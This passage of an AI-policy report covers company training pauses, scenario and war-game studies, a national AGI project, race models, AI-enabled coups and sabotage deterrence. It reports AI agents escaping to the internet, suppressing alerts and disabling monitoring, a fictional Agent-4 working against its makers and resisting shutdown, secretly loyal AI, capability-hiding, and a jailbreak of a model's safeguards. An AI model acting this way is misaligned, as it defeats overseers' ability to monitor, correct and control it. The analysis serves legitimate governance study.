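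The length of the pauses gives a rough idea of how far they set the companies back. OpenAI's two pauses add up to about 25 days, more than a quarter of a three-month lead. On 30 November Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and broadest phase of training, by at least six weeks. That is nearly half of a three-month lead. Both figures overstate the loss, because the companies carried on with other work. OpenAI's new monitoring is a permanent addition, which the company estimates adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

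Most of the evidence that pausing is expensive comes from the companies, which would benefit from rules that also restricted their rivals. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the delay. This suggests that investors were not alarmed, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models, but Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and makes the optimistic assumption that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extreme capabilities. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, so Anthropic's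 voluntary commitment falls far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. Six waits of 60 to 90 days come close, at 12 to 18 months. Both totals overstate the delay, since researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

### The argument that the system corrected itself

Defenders of the present stage can read the same events as a success. OpenAI disclosed the break-in itself and restricted its research at once. It invited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and by 26 August they had published a 91-page analysis alongside the company's own report (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic searched its records and admitted incidents that nobody else had made public. The two leading companies paused risky training within weeks, without a new law, while California took almost four months to file a lawsuit. Helen Toner, a former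 member of OpenAI's board, called the August pause a positive sign. In her view, good pacing means taking as long as necessary to meet a reasonable safety standard.

This reading is right that the engineers who ran the systems responded faster than any regulator could have under a 2025 statute whose drafters had not foreseen this kind of incident.

The evidence that the correction worked is weaker. In August OpenAI said it had put new controls between risky research and the internet. An agent got online 33 days later, on 20 September, and the company admitted that its safety case had assumed this could not happen. Early in October, according to California's complaint, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A defender could fairly answer that OpenAI found these failures too, and that the September one did far less harm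 than July's. But if the complaint is right that two-thirds of the incidents stayed out of public view, outsiders have seen mainly the corrections the company chose to disclose.

The companies were also under legal pressure. The attorneys general wrote to OpenAI two weeks before it announced its first pause, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes a lawsuit or a scandal unusually expensive. Fear of regulation is one of the incentives that Winter and Bullock describe, so some of the credit for "self-correction" belongs to the governments that might have stepped in.

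The companies also faced easier conditions than they may next time. In August the two leaders held back at about the same time, which limited how much either could lose to the other. In September OpenAI stopped alone, but for only 11 days. No leading company has yet paused for several months while a close rival kept training.

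## Scenarios and role-play exercises about the years before advanced AI

Most of the stages that planners propose for the years before advanced AI have never happened. For example, no leading company has yet held back for months while a close rival kept training, so there is no record of the results. Researchers study these stages by writing scenarios, which are detailed accounts of one possible course of events, and by running exercises in which people play the governments and companies involved.

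Writing a scenario can test whether a plan is coherent, because the writer has to decide who acts, in what order and why, and this exposes missing steps. But a coherent scenario can still be very unlikely, so scenarios are more useful for finding faults in a plan than for showing that it would work.

### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published in October 2025, turns this into a test for AI policies. A planner writes a plausible sequence of events in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the planner asks what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done what serves it best, given what the others are doing. If the planner can't write such a scenario, the policy has a serious problem, but writing one is only a first step toward justifying the policy.

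One of the project's examples is liability, the policy of making AI companies pay for the harm their systems cause. In 2027, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is using a model called Agent-4 to speed up its AI research fiftyfold, but does not know whether Agent-4 shares its goals. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. If OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, it may lose control of it. If it shuts Agent-4 down, its research slows and DeepCent takes the lead. If Congress had passed a strict liability law in 2026, the law might have prevented some risky product releases, but it would hardly affect this choice, because OpenBrain fears falling behind China more than being sued, and no court could award damages after an AI takeover.

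The AI Futures Project accepts that whether liability would work depends on the scenario. It could work where the main danger is misuse, because the courts would survive to enforce it. In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, similarly, the damage was small and OpenAI was still there to be sued. A supporter could also say that liability was only meant to solve part of the problem. The project responds by asking how likely a scenario is in which that part matters, and how implausible the writer had to make the story to reach it.

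The method also changed the project's plans. In the next scenario, the writers wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had AI that could outperform the best programmers. They realised that much of the technology for verifying a pause did not exist, so they went back and added a crash programme to build it.

The equilibrium question works best for actors who pursue their interests consistently. One reader of the post objected that President Trump's tariffs and export controls did not fit this pattern, and that a public insult from Xi Jinping could transform American policy without changing American interests. The AI Futures Project allows for leaders who misjudge their interests, but wants the writer to explain why. Anyone proposing a deal between two presidents should probably write at least one scenario in which one of them acts impulsively.

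### Where written scenarios place the political breakdown

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, is a story with two endings. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The political crisis comes in October 2027, when a whistleblower leaks evidence that Agent-4, an AI built by the fictional company OpenBrain, is working against its makers. The public is angry, but a small committee of officials and OpenBrain executives, who are afraid of losing to China, decides what to do. In one ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 running, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, it slows development, and people, or at least a small group of them, keep control.

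By early 2026 OpenBrain's dominance looked unrealistic, because several real companies were competing for the lead. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore retells the story. In this version, two American rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 fights back when OpenBrain tries to shut it down. In mid-2027 an AI agent removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, and four patients die. Protests break out in several states, and Congress passes a long-debated law requiring companies to submit their models for national security tests. In November the president makes OpenBrain sell most of its computing power to a competitor.

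The story assumes both closer competition and a somewhat more competent government, so it cannot show how much each contributed to earlier regulation.

*The future of AI*, published in July 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, describes five futures with two endings each. The think tank listed 25 factors that could change important decisions and kept nine that seemed fairly independent of one another, including whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether at least 20 countries sign a binding safety agreement. Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy and grouped the rest.

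The team left public backlash out of its final nine factors because it saw backlash mainly as a cause of other factors, such as a treaty. It also set a very high threshold, counting backlash only if more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanted to shut down AI progress completely. Most Americans in 2026 held the much milder view that AI was advancing too fast. By the centre's definition, the United States had no backlash that year, even though voters approved almost every local restriction on data centres that reached the ballot.

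The team also ruled out a US-China arms race in any world where AI cannot automate AI research, because they thought AI would not become a big enough national security priority without that ability. This seems too confident, since governments can start a race just because they fear the other side will make a breakthrough, even if it never does.

Backlash still appears in the stories themselves. In the ending called "Decentralised mayhem", governments have put off regulation while open models seemed useful. A research group then strips the safeguards from a powerful model that anyone can download. A wave of cyberattacks follows, and protests break out in major capitals. The United States, the European Union and China hastily ban the publication of large models, but nobody can recall the copies already online.

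The UK Government Office for Science prepared *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Its five scenarios leave out British policy because they were written for testing policies, and they also exclude mostly favourable futures. In one scenario, companies profit from automation and face a strong public backlash. An update published in June, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), explains how the office chose the original five. Its team combined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. It eliminated all but 13 as implausible or incoherent, and experts voted on which to keep. The update adds job losses as a separate, sixth uncertainty and includes a new, more hopeful scenario.

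In the update's "Transformation Economy", AI pushes British unemployment to recession levels, large protests follow and AI becomes the decisive political issue. But populist parties also campaign against AI in "Slow Burn", where progress slows and few people lose their jobs. The United States in 2026 was more like "Slow Burn" in this respect, because voters turned against data centres before any mass unemployment. The arms race appears in "Take-Off", where the United States controls the best systems, China is close behind and developers neglect safety.

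These scenarios leave out British policy, so they describe the pressure on the British authorities but not their response. This limits what the scenarios can show about stability. The 2023 team thought it implausible that the government would do nothing until 2030. Planners have to add a government response to each scenario themselves and work out what would follow.

### How AI 2027's political predictions fared

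*AI 2027* is specific enough about dates to check.

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Date in the story | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China begins to nationalise AI research and pool its companies' work | Mid-2026 | China's leading companies were still releasing rival models |
| The Pentagon quietly starts contracting with the leading American company | Late 2026 | OpenAI won a publicly announced contract in June 2025 |
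| AI unsettles the job market for junior software engineers | Late 2026 | Employment of young Americans in exposed jobs had fallen behind, though the cause was disputed |
| About 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Late 2026 | Opponents relied mainly on local campaigns and ballots |
| A leak alarms the public about a company's control of its AI | October 2027 | OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 |

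*AI 2027* correctly predicted that opposition to AI and anxiety about entry-level jobs would grow by late 2026, but it misjudged how Americans would act on them. The scenario includes a protest but omits the midterm elections, and it attributes the anger to jobs, while many real voters were worried about their electricity bills. Someone who used the scenario for planning would have prepared for demonstrations in Washington and overlooked the zoning disputes in places like Wilmington, Ohio.

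AI 2027 also predicted that companies would race for longer before considering a slowdown. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, does not seriously consider slowing down until October 2027, but OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in the summer of 2026, after incidents involving much weaker systems than the scenario's Agent-4. Public alarm about a company losing control of its AI came 15 months earlier than in the scenario.

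These misses do not discredit the whole scenario. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for superhuman AI, but it was not their median estimate. Their most important predictions also concern 2027 and later, so nobody can check them yet.

### Role-play exercises

In a written scenario, one team decides what every actor does, while in a role-play exercise different people make those decisions and may not behave as a planner expects.

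In *Intelligence Rising*, players represent the American and Chinese governments and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. The paper first appeared in 2024, so all the games took place before the incidents and elections of 2026. Races between players tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements, but had trouble making them robust. Cybersecurity and unexpected crises repeatedly changed the course of play. These findings rest on what facilitators noticed, which is weaker evidence than a count of how the games ended.

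RAND, an American research organisation, runs shorter exercises about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Ten to 16 people spend two hours playing senior members of the US National Security Council, with no preparation. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players advise the president on how to respond to a crisis, then advise again after the crisis has developed.

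*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots". Players first learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then an American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support. Given the same information, players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. The more decisive players thought getting AGI first would be, the more they favoured measures that might destabilise relations with China, some of which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

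In another report from the same series, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of "Robot Insurgency", a game that begins with a huge cyberattack by an unknown attacker. About a week later in the game, investigators trace the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. Players favoured completely different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They also thought the government would need help from AI companies to analyse the agents and had no adequate plan for shutting down infected systems. In the real break-in of 2026, OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible, so officials did not have to work out who was to blame, the question that had divided the players most.

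Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on ten more exercises, with 119 participants, about a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The three reports cover 20 runs, a small share of the "hundreds" that RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has held. The format is good at showing where American officials might disagree. But nobody plays China, and each run ends with a recommendation, so the players never find out whether their advice would have worked.

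The AI Futures Project's tabletop games include opponents, with different people playing governments, companies and the AIs themselves. A game can last six hours or more. The person playing the AIs draws the AIs' goals at random from a range that includes safe and dangerous ones. The project finds the games useful because each player follows the incentives of one role, which keeps the resulting story roughly in equilibrium.

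One participant has described two of these games. In the first, an American government that was unusually worried about AI led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the worried and competent government, and the AIs won easily. The participant attributed the difference to bargaining power. The United States was ahead, so it could expect to win the race if talks failed, and China was glad to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China had nothing comparable to offer an American government that was ahead and unafraid, and even Brazil did not dare to support China's proposal.

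The second game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly, so the result may reflect one player's choices as much as China's position. Two games cannot settle the matter, but they raise the question of whether a plan that relies on an agreement still works if the country that wants the agreement is the one behind.

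### The limits of scenario evidence

The writer's choice of turning points in a scenario affects which events seem to matter. *AI 2027* splits at a committee meeting, so that meeting seems to decide humanity's future. If the story had split at the midterm elections instead, the same events would have seemed to depend on voters.

Players know that they are in a game. An official who recommends a pause in a two-hour exercise does not have to defend it to Congress or risk losing an election. Someone willing to bomb a data centre in a game might hesitate to kill real people. In the AI Futures Project's games, a human also has to play an AI that is better at persuasion than any human, and the participant who described the two games was unsure whether real AIs would be as persuasive.

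An exercise run only a few times can also miss common outcomes. If an outcome has a 50% chance of occurring in each run, it will be absent from all four runs of an exercise about 6% of the time. More runs would reduce this problem but would not correct a mistaken rule. If the designers overestimate how easily states can detect cheating, for example, agreements will last too long in every run.

Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely. A scenario with ten turning points, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, has about an 11% chance of coming true in full. Psychologists have found that people rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them, an effect known as the simulation heuristic. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this risk and suggests writing several scenarios with different starting points.

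In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) warns that popular stories can fix people's attention on implausible futures, and notes that experts' predictions about AI have also tended to be poor. He considers workshops, scenarios and role-play perhaps the most promising tools, provided that they are realistic and use good data. Avin helped create the role-play game *Intelligence Rising*, so he is not a neutral judge, but he claims only that these tools can prepare people for more possibilities, not that they can predict which one will happen.

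A plan written as an optimistic forecast is also hard to interpret because it mixes prediction with advice. The AI Futures Project presented *AI 2027* as a forecast and said that its next major scenario would be a recommendation. When Washington and Beijing reach a deal in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a reader cannot tell from the story alone whether the writers expect the deal or only want it. The lack of a deal would count against a forecast, but advice can be good even if governments ignore it. Writers can reduce the confusion by giving separate probabilities for the main steps, as the AI Futures Project did when it estimated how likely its US-China agreement was to collapse.

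## A single national AI project

The best-known account of a national AI project also mixes forecast and advice. In "IV. The Project", a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He says his main claim is descriptive, but he also calls the project the only sane option. Later that year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

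### From merger to safety

Aschenbrenner's plan has four steps:

1. The leading companies merge, more or less "voluntarily", into a joint venture with the government and the big cloud providers. They would work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.
2. The project secures its work. A few hundred researchers move to a guarded site and accept vetting and constant monitoring. Intelligence agencies help protect the data centres and the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI.
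3. The project builds a lead over China by pooling American and allied scientists and chips.
4. It spends part of the lead on safety. If tests of a new system look worrying, for example, it might delay the next training run by three months.

Afterwards the United States would use its position to stop other countries from building superintelligence, and offer them a share of the peaceful benefits in return. Companies would go back to developing civilian products once "the initial peril has passed". Aschenbrenner is much clearer about when this stage would begin than when it would end, because he gives no test for whether the peril has passed.

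He acknowledges that government is often slow to respond. Officials gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for early uranium research, and in 1941 they ignored a British report on the bomb for months. He expects the US government to respond to AI as it did to the pandemic in March 2020, when it dismissed the threat and then spent more than a tenth of GDP on it within weeks. If the government steps in only after an intelligence explosion has begun, foreign spies will probably have copied the AI secrets already, so he would like the project to start a couple of years earlier.

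### What the project needs in order to work

Barnett and Scher think that the US government will probably attempt a project like this, although they consider it too dangerous. It could nationalise the AI companies, form a partnership with them or start its own project. Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets a president put government orders ahead of private ones, is one possible legal route. The Manhattan and Apollo programmes each cost about half a percent of GDP in their peak years. The same share today would be roughly $150 billion a year, far less than the trillions in Aschenbrenner's plan.

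The project needs a lead over China and a way to verify it. Testing Chinese models would not be enough, because a developer can train a model to hide its abilities from anyone without a password. American intelligence would also have to track chip production, data centres and whether leading Chinese researchers had stopped publishing.

Barnett and Scher list seven ways in which the project could fail:

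| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Insufficient lead | China overtakes the United States |
| Spread of dangerous capabilities | Terrorists obtain AI that helps them make biological weapons |
| War | The threat of an intelligence explosion leads to fighting between the United States and China |
| Technical limits | Automated research produces too little progress |
| Misalignment | Rushed developers build AI with goals of its own and lose control of it |
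| No decisive advantage | Superintelligence cannot prevent nuclear retaliation |
| Governance failure | A small group uses the AI to seize power |

Any one of these seven would defeat the project's aims, so even with a 90% chance of avoiding each, the project would have only about a 48% chance of avoiding them all. Some of the remedies also work against each other. For instance, faster progress protects the American lead but leaves less time to test for misalignment and gives China more reason for alarm.

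### How far state control went in 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order on voluntary government review of new AI models, published in the Federal Register. The order allows 30 days for the review. A May draft had allowed 90, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or advance approval for AI models.

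Ten days later the government used an export control directive to force two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market. Anthropic had released them on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the directive arrived on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

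Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traces the directive to Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, but it still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both models. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change and wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to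 vetted partners.

A client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. The government had withdrawn a leading commercial model within hours, without a new law or a public hearing. But it had only restricted who could use two finished models. It had not merged any companies or taken over their research, so the United States was still far from Aschenbrenner's first step.

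Barnett and Scher mention immigration as a way to gather AI talent, but a merged project that applied June's nationality rule would exclude its own foreign researchers.

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a transparent and fair process. When the controls ended, it promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models, along with staff and computing power for government tests.

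Others disagree about whether the state should go further. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (Adam Thierer, R Street Institute, 2026) argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control, always on the same grounds. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues for taking a dangerous technology away from "oligarchs" who threaten people's jobs and freedom, so support for nationalisation no longer comes only from people who want to beat China.

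A national project would still face the backlash against data centres. Aschenbrenner expects such a project to build a trillion-dollar cluster in record time, but in November voters approved almost every local data-centre restriction on the ballot. The federal government might find a way to overrule the towns, but people who now blame developers would then blame it instead.

### A mathematical model of the race

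One argument for merging the companies is that fewer competitors should mean less pressure to cut corners. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this pressure with n teams. Each team's capability c is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and m, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When m is large, skill matters more than risk-taking.

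A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/m. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/m. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely, at an expected cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

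s = m/(ne),

with s capped at 1. For two teams with m = 1 and e = 1, this gives s = 1/(2 × 1) = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, s = 1/(2 × 0.5) = 1, and the risk disappears.

Information makes the result worse. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with m = 1:

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
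| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

If teams can see each other's progress, the leader knows how cautious it can be. With a lead of Δ over the second team and enmity e between the teams, it can choose a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, before the second team would want to take more risks and overtake it. This is a formal version of Aschenbrenner's last step, in which the project uses its lead to work on safety. A leader that is barely ahead can take almost no precautions without being overtaken. Halving the enmity helps the leader as much as doubling the lead.

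The model also shows why merging companies might not help. If nobody has information, safety depends on the number of teams (n) and their enmity (e) only through the product ne. Five companies with an enmity of 0.4 and two national projects with an enmity of 1 both have ne = 2, so they choose the same level of safety. A company might accept a competitor's success as an ordinary business defeat, while the US and Chinese governments might each see the other's success as a catastrophe. Merging makes the race safer only if the number of teams falls by a larger factor than the enmity rises.

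The model is very simplified. It assumes that every pair of teams has the same level of enmity, that nobody steals anything or attacks anyone, and that the winner's success poses no danger to its own country. The teams also cannot negotiate. Armstrong and colleagues note that an agreement could move teams away from the dangerous equilibrium, but that secrecy can prevent the trust this requires. The result on information is therefore a poor argument against inspections that form part of a deal.

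### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who accepts two assumptions made by advocates of a race to superintelligence should want to avoid that race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

A decisive advantage would require a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. The new system would also have to defeat those rivals' nuclear deterrents. But a sudden leap leaves researchers very little time to develop ways of controlling the system, and an AI that could overwhelm the armies of great powers would be disastrous if it escaped control. Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is both more likely and more harmful if AI can provide a decisive advantage,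 but they take no position on how likely it is overall.

Security is another problem. If foreign spies can get into the project, rivals will keep pace with it, as the Soviet Union did by stealing secrets from the original Manhattan Project. If spies cannot get in, rivals may attack the project before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war. Its rivals could fail to understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. They could fail to notice how far the project had progressed, which is unlikely given the energy, chips and people it would use. Or they could believe that they had a good chance of winning, but this would require a race so close that the United States had no lead that would give it time for safety work.

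Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each country would race whatever the other did. In their illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability q. Its average payoff is 10q if it holds back and 2q + (1 − q) if it races, so holding back is better whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11%.

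That low threshold depends on the value of 2 for winning alone. If a government sets the value at 9, it should hold back only if q is above 50%. At 12, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and the government should race however much it trusts its rival. Much of Aschenbrenner's disagreement with Katzke and Futerman is about this value. Katzke and Futerman think that war, loss of control and the end of democracy at home would make victory worth little. Aschenbrenner thinks that a competent project could avoid these dangers, so he would set the value much higher.

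Other recent work agrees with Katzke and Futerman. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. But supporters of a national project have two good replies. First, racing is also a stable outcome of a trust dilemma, so if China is already racing, holding back alone is the worst choice. Second, someone can want a national project just to keep AI away from spies and terrorists, without believing in a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman's argument has less force against a project with that aim, as long as China can distinguish it from one that seeks such an advantage.

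### How a few people could use the project to seize power

Coups have always needed cooperation. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) treats military coups as coordination problems. Most officers want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side, so plotters try to convince them that the coup has already succeeded, often by broadcasting from a captured radio station. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow had tanks on the streets, but their coup collapsed within days after key units did not storm the Russian parliament building.

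Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could make this cooperation unnecessary, even in an established democracy. It describes three risk factors.

The first is AI that is loyal to a single leader. In one of Forethought's examples, a government rushes to replace soldiers with robots during a crisis. The robots' developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state but don't specify which takes priority, so some robots follow illegal orders.

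The second is secret loyalty. The head of an AI project could order the AI systems that do its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could then do the same to later ones, including military systems that pass every security test. Researchers have built small-scale demonstrations of AI that hides its goals until it can act on them.

The third is exclusive access to the best AI for designing weapons, hacking and planning. A few people with millions of expert AI systems working for them would need far fewer human allies.

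Robots that obey one person do not wait to see which side is winning, as officers do in Singh's account, so they remove the main obstacle to a coup within the forces they replace. But as long as human officers command most of the army, plotters have to win them over or stop them from intervening. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces away. The danger from loyal robots therefore grows as armies automate, but exclusive access could be dangerous as soon as a project's AI surpasses human experts, even if the army has no robots.

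A national project would deliberately give very few people exclusive access to its most advanced systems, because its security depends on that restriction. Forethought considers the risk of a coup significantly higher with a single leading project than with several, although executives of competing companies could also attempt one. It advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. It also wants armies to buy AI from several independent suppliers, which would be difficult if the leading companies had all merged.

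No one has yet attempted such a coup, and it would take AI far more capable than the systems that existed when Forethought wrote in April 2025. The argument rests on the fact that even dictators today need soldiers and civil servants to obey them.

### What the next president would inherit

A leader could take control of a national AI project by winning an election, without a coup. Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion to be under way by 2028 or 2029. The Constitution bars Trump from another term, so a new president will take office in January 2029. On Aschenbrenner's timetable, that could be the project's most dangerous moment. The new president could replace the project's leaders, change its safety rules or turn it to domestic uses.

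*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) examines a related problem in ordinary public administration. Before officials can use AI to decide cases, they need clear criteria and records that show each decision is lawful. These make violations easier to catch, but they also create a stable boundary between what passes review and what reviewers flag, which a later government with bad intentions can learn. For example, a president who wanted to turn a regulator against political opponents would once have had to persuade many officials to bend the rules. With an AI system, a few loyal officials could keep revising each case until it passed.

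In Peterson's model, a government sets up safeguards, agencies adopt AI under pressure to modernise, and then a successor takes power who is autocratic with probability δ. Once the safeguards deter open violations, making the rules more standard and easier to audit can increase the danger, because such rules are also easier to learn. Later democratic governments may find the system hard to dismantle.

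The model does not cover projects that develop frontier AI, but it raises a problem for the transparent process Anthropic wants. A directive with no stated reasons gives a president wide discretion, while a detailed statute would show a hostile president what the courts will accept. The statute is probably still safer, because judges can enforce it.

The risk of abuse also grows the longer the project lasts. If each new president independently had a 10% chance of abusing it, the chance that at least one would do so would rise to about 47% over the six elections before 2050.

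### Which benefits depend on a long lead

Supporters can answer many of these objections by pointing to benefits that private companies would struggle to provide, most immediately better security. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies, and Aschenbrenner doubts that any company could withstand an all-out effort by Chinese intelligence. Better security would help even if the lead were short, and it might be needed to keep that lead. But the government could also require better security and help pay for it while the companies stayed separate, so security alone is a weak argument for a merger.

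Aschenbrenner argues for a single accountable authority because he thinks no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. Courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American government for more than two centuries, whereas in his view the special governance arrangements of AI companies failed their first test. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials, because even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. Washington could set up this authority without any lead over China, but overseeing it properly would take time, and a project only weeks ahead would be under pressure to skip hearings and audits. Forethought's warning applies here too, because generals cannot refuse orders that go straight to machines.

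A merger would also immediately end the race between American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic could each pause training in the summer of 2026 without knowing what the other was doing, which could not happen inside one organisation with one schedule. But the merger would lead to slower, safer work only if the project were well ahead of China, because otherwise a race between governments would replace the race between companies.

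The plan is meant to provide time for safety research, and that time depends entirely on the project's lead over China. If the project were six months ahead, the three-month delay in Aschenbrenner's example would use up half the lead, and the theft of one set of model weights could eliminate the rest. Barnett and Scher think the safety problems might take years or decades to solve, and no plausible lead would last that long.

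They therefore want any national project to decide in advance which warning signs should make it stop, and to use its resources to help enforce a worldwide halt if those signs appear. A halt would be easier with a single American developer, because the government would have fewer projects to stop. Without such a plan, if the project broke down halfway, its rivals would already have started projects of their own, and a small group in Washington would still control the most powerful AI in the country. The people running the project would probably decide whether to stop, and stopping might require them to give up their own power.

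## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

If one national project pulled ahead, rival governments would have a reason to attack it before it finished. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposes using this threat to create a period of stability. It calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

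The central claim of *Superintelligence Strategy* is that if any state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals will disable the project. A state that built superintelligence and kept control of it could develop weapons that no other army could resist. A state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals would fear for their survival in either case, so they would act before knowing which one they faced. If every government expects this response, none should make the bid.

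MAIM partly describes the current situation. Governments already have spies and military hackers, and large AI projects are easy to damage, so rivals can threaten sabotage without signing a treaty. This makes MAIM much easier to establish than most alternatives, but it is more doubtful whether it would last.

### From spying to missile strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions. States start by spying on each other's AI projects. The next step is covert sabotage, in which an insider or a hacker spoils a training run so that the model performs badly. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them come next, followed by physical strikes on the data centres. In the worst case, a state could threaten targets unrelated to AI. The lower steps are meant to warn a racing state while it can still back down without a war.

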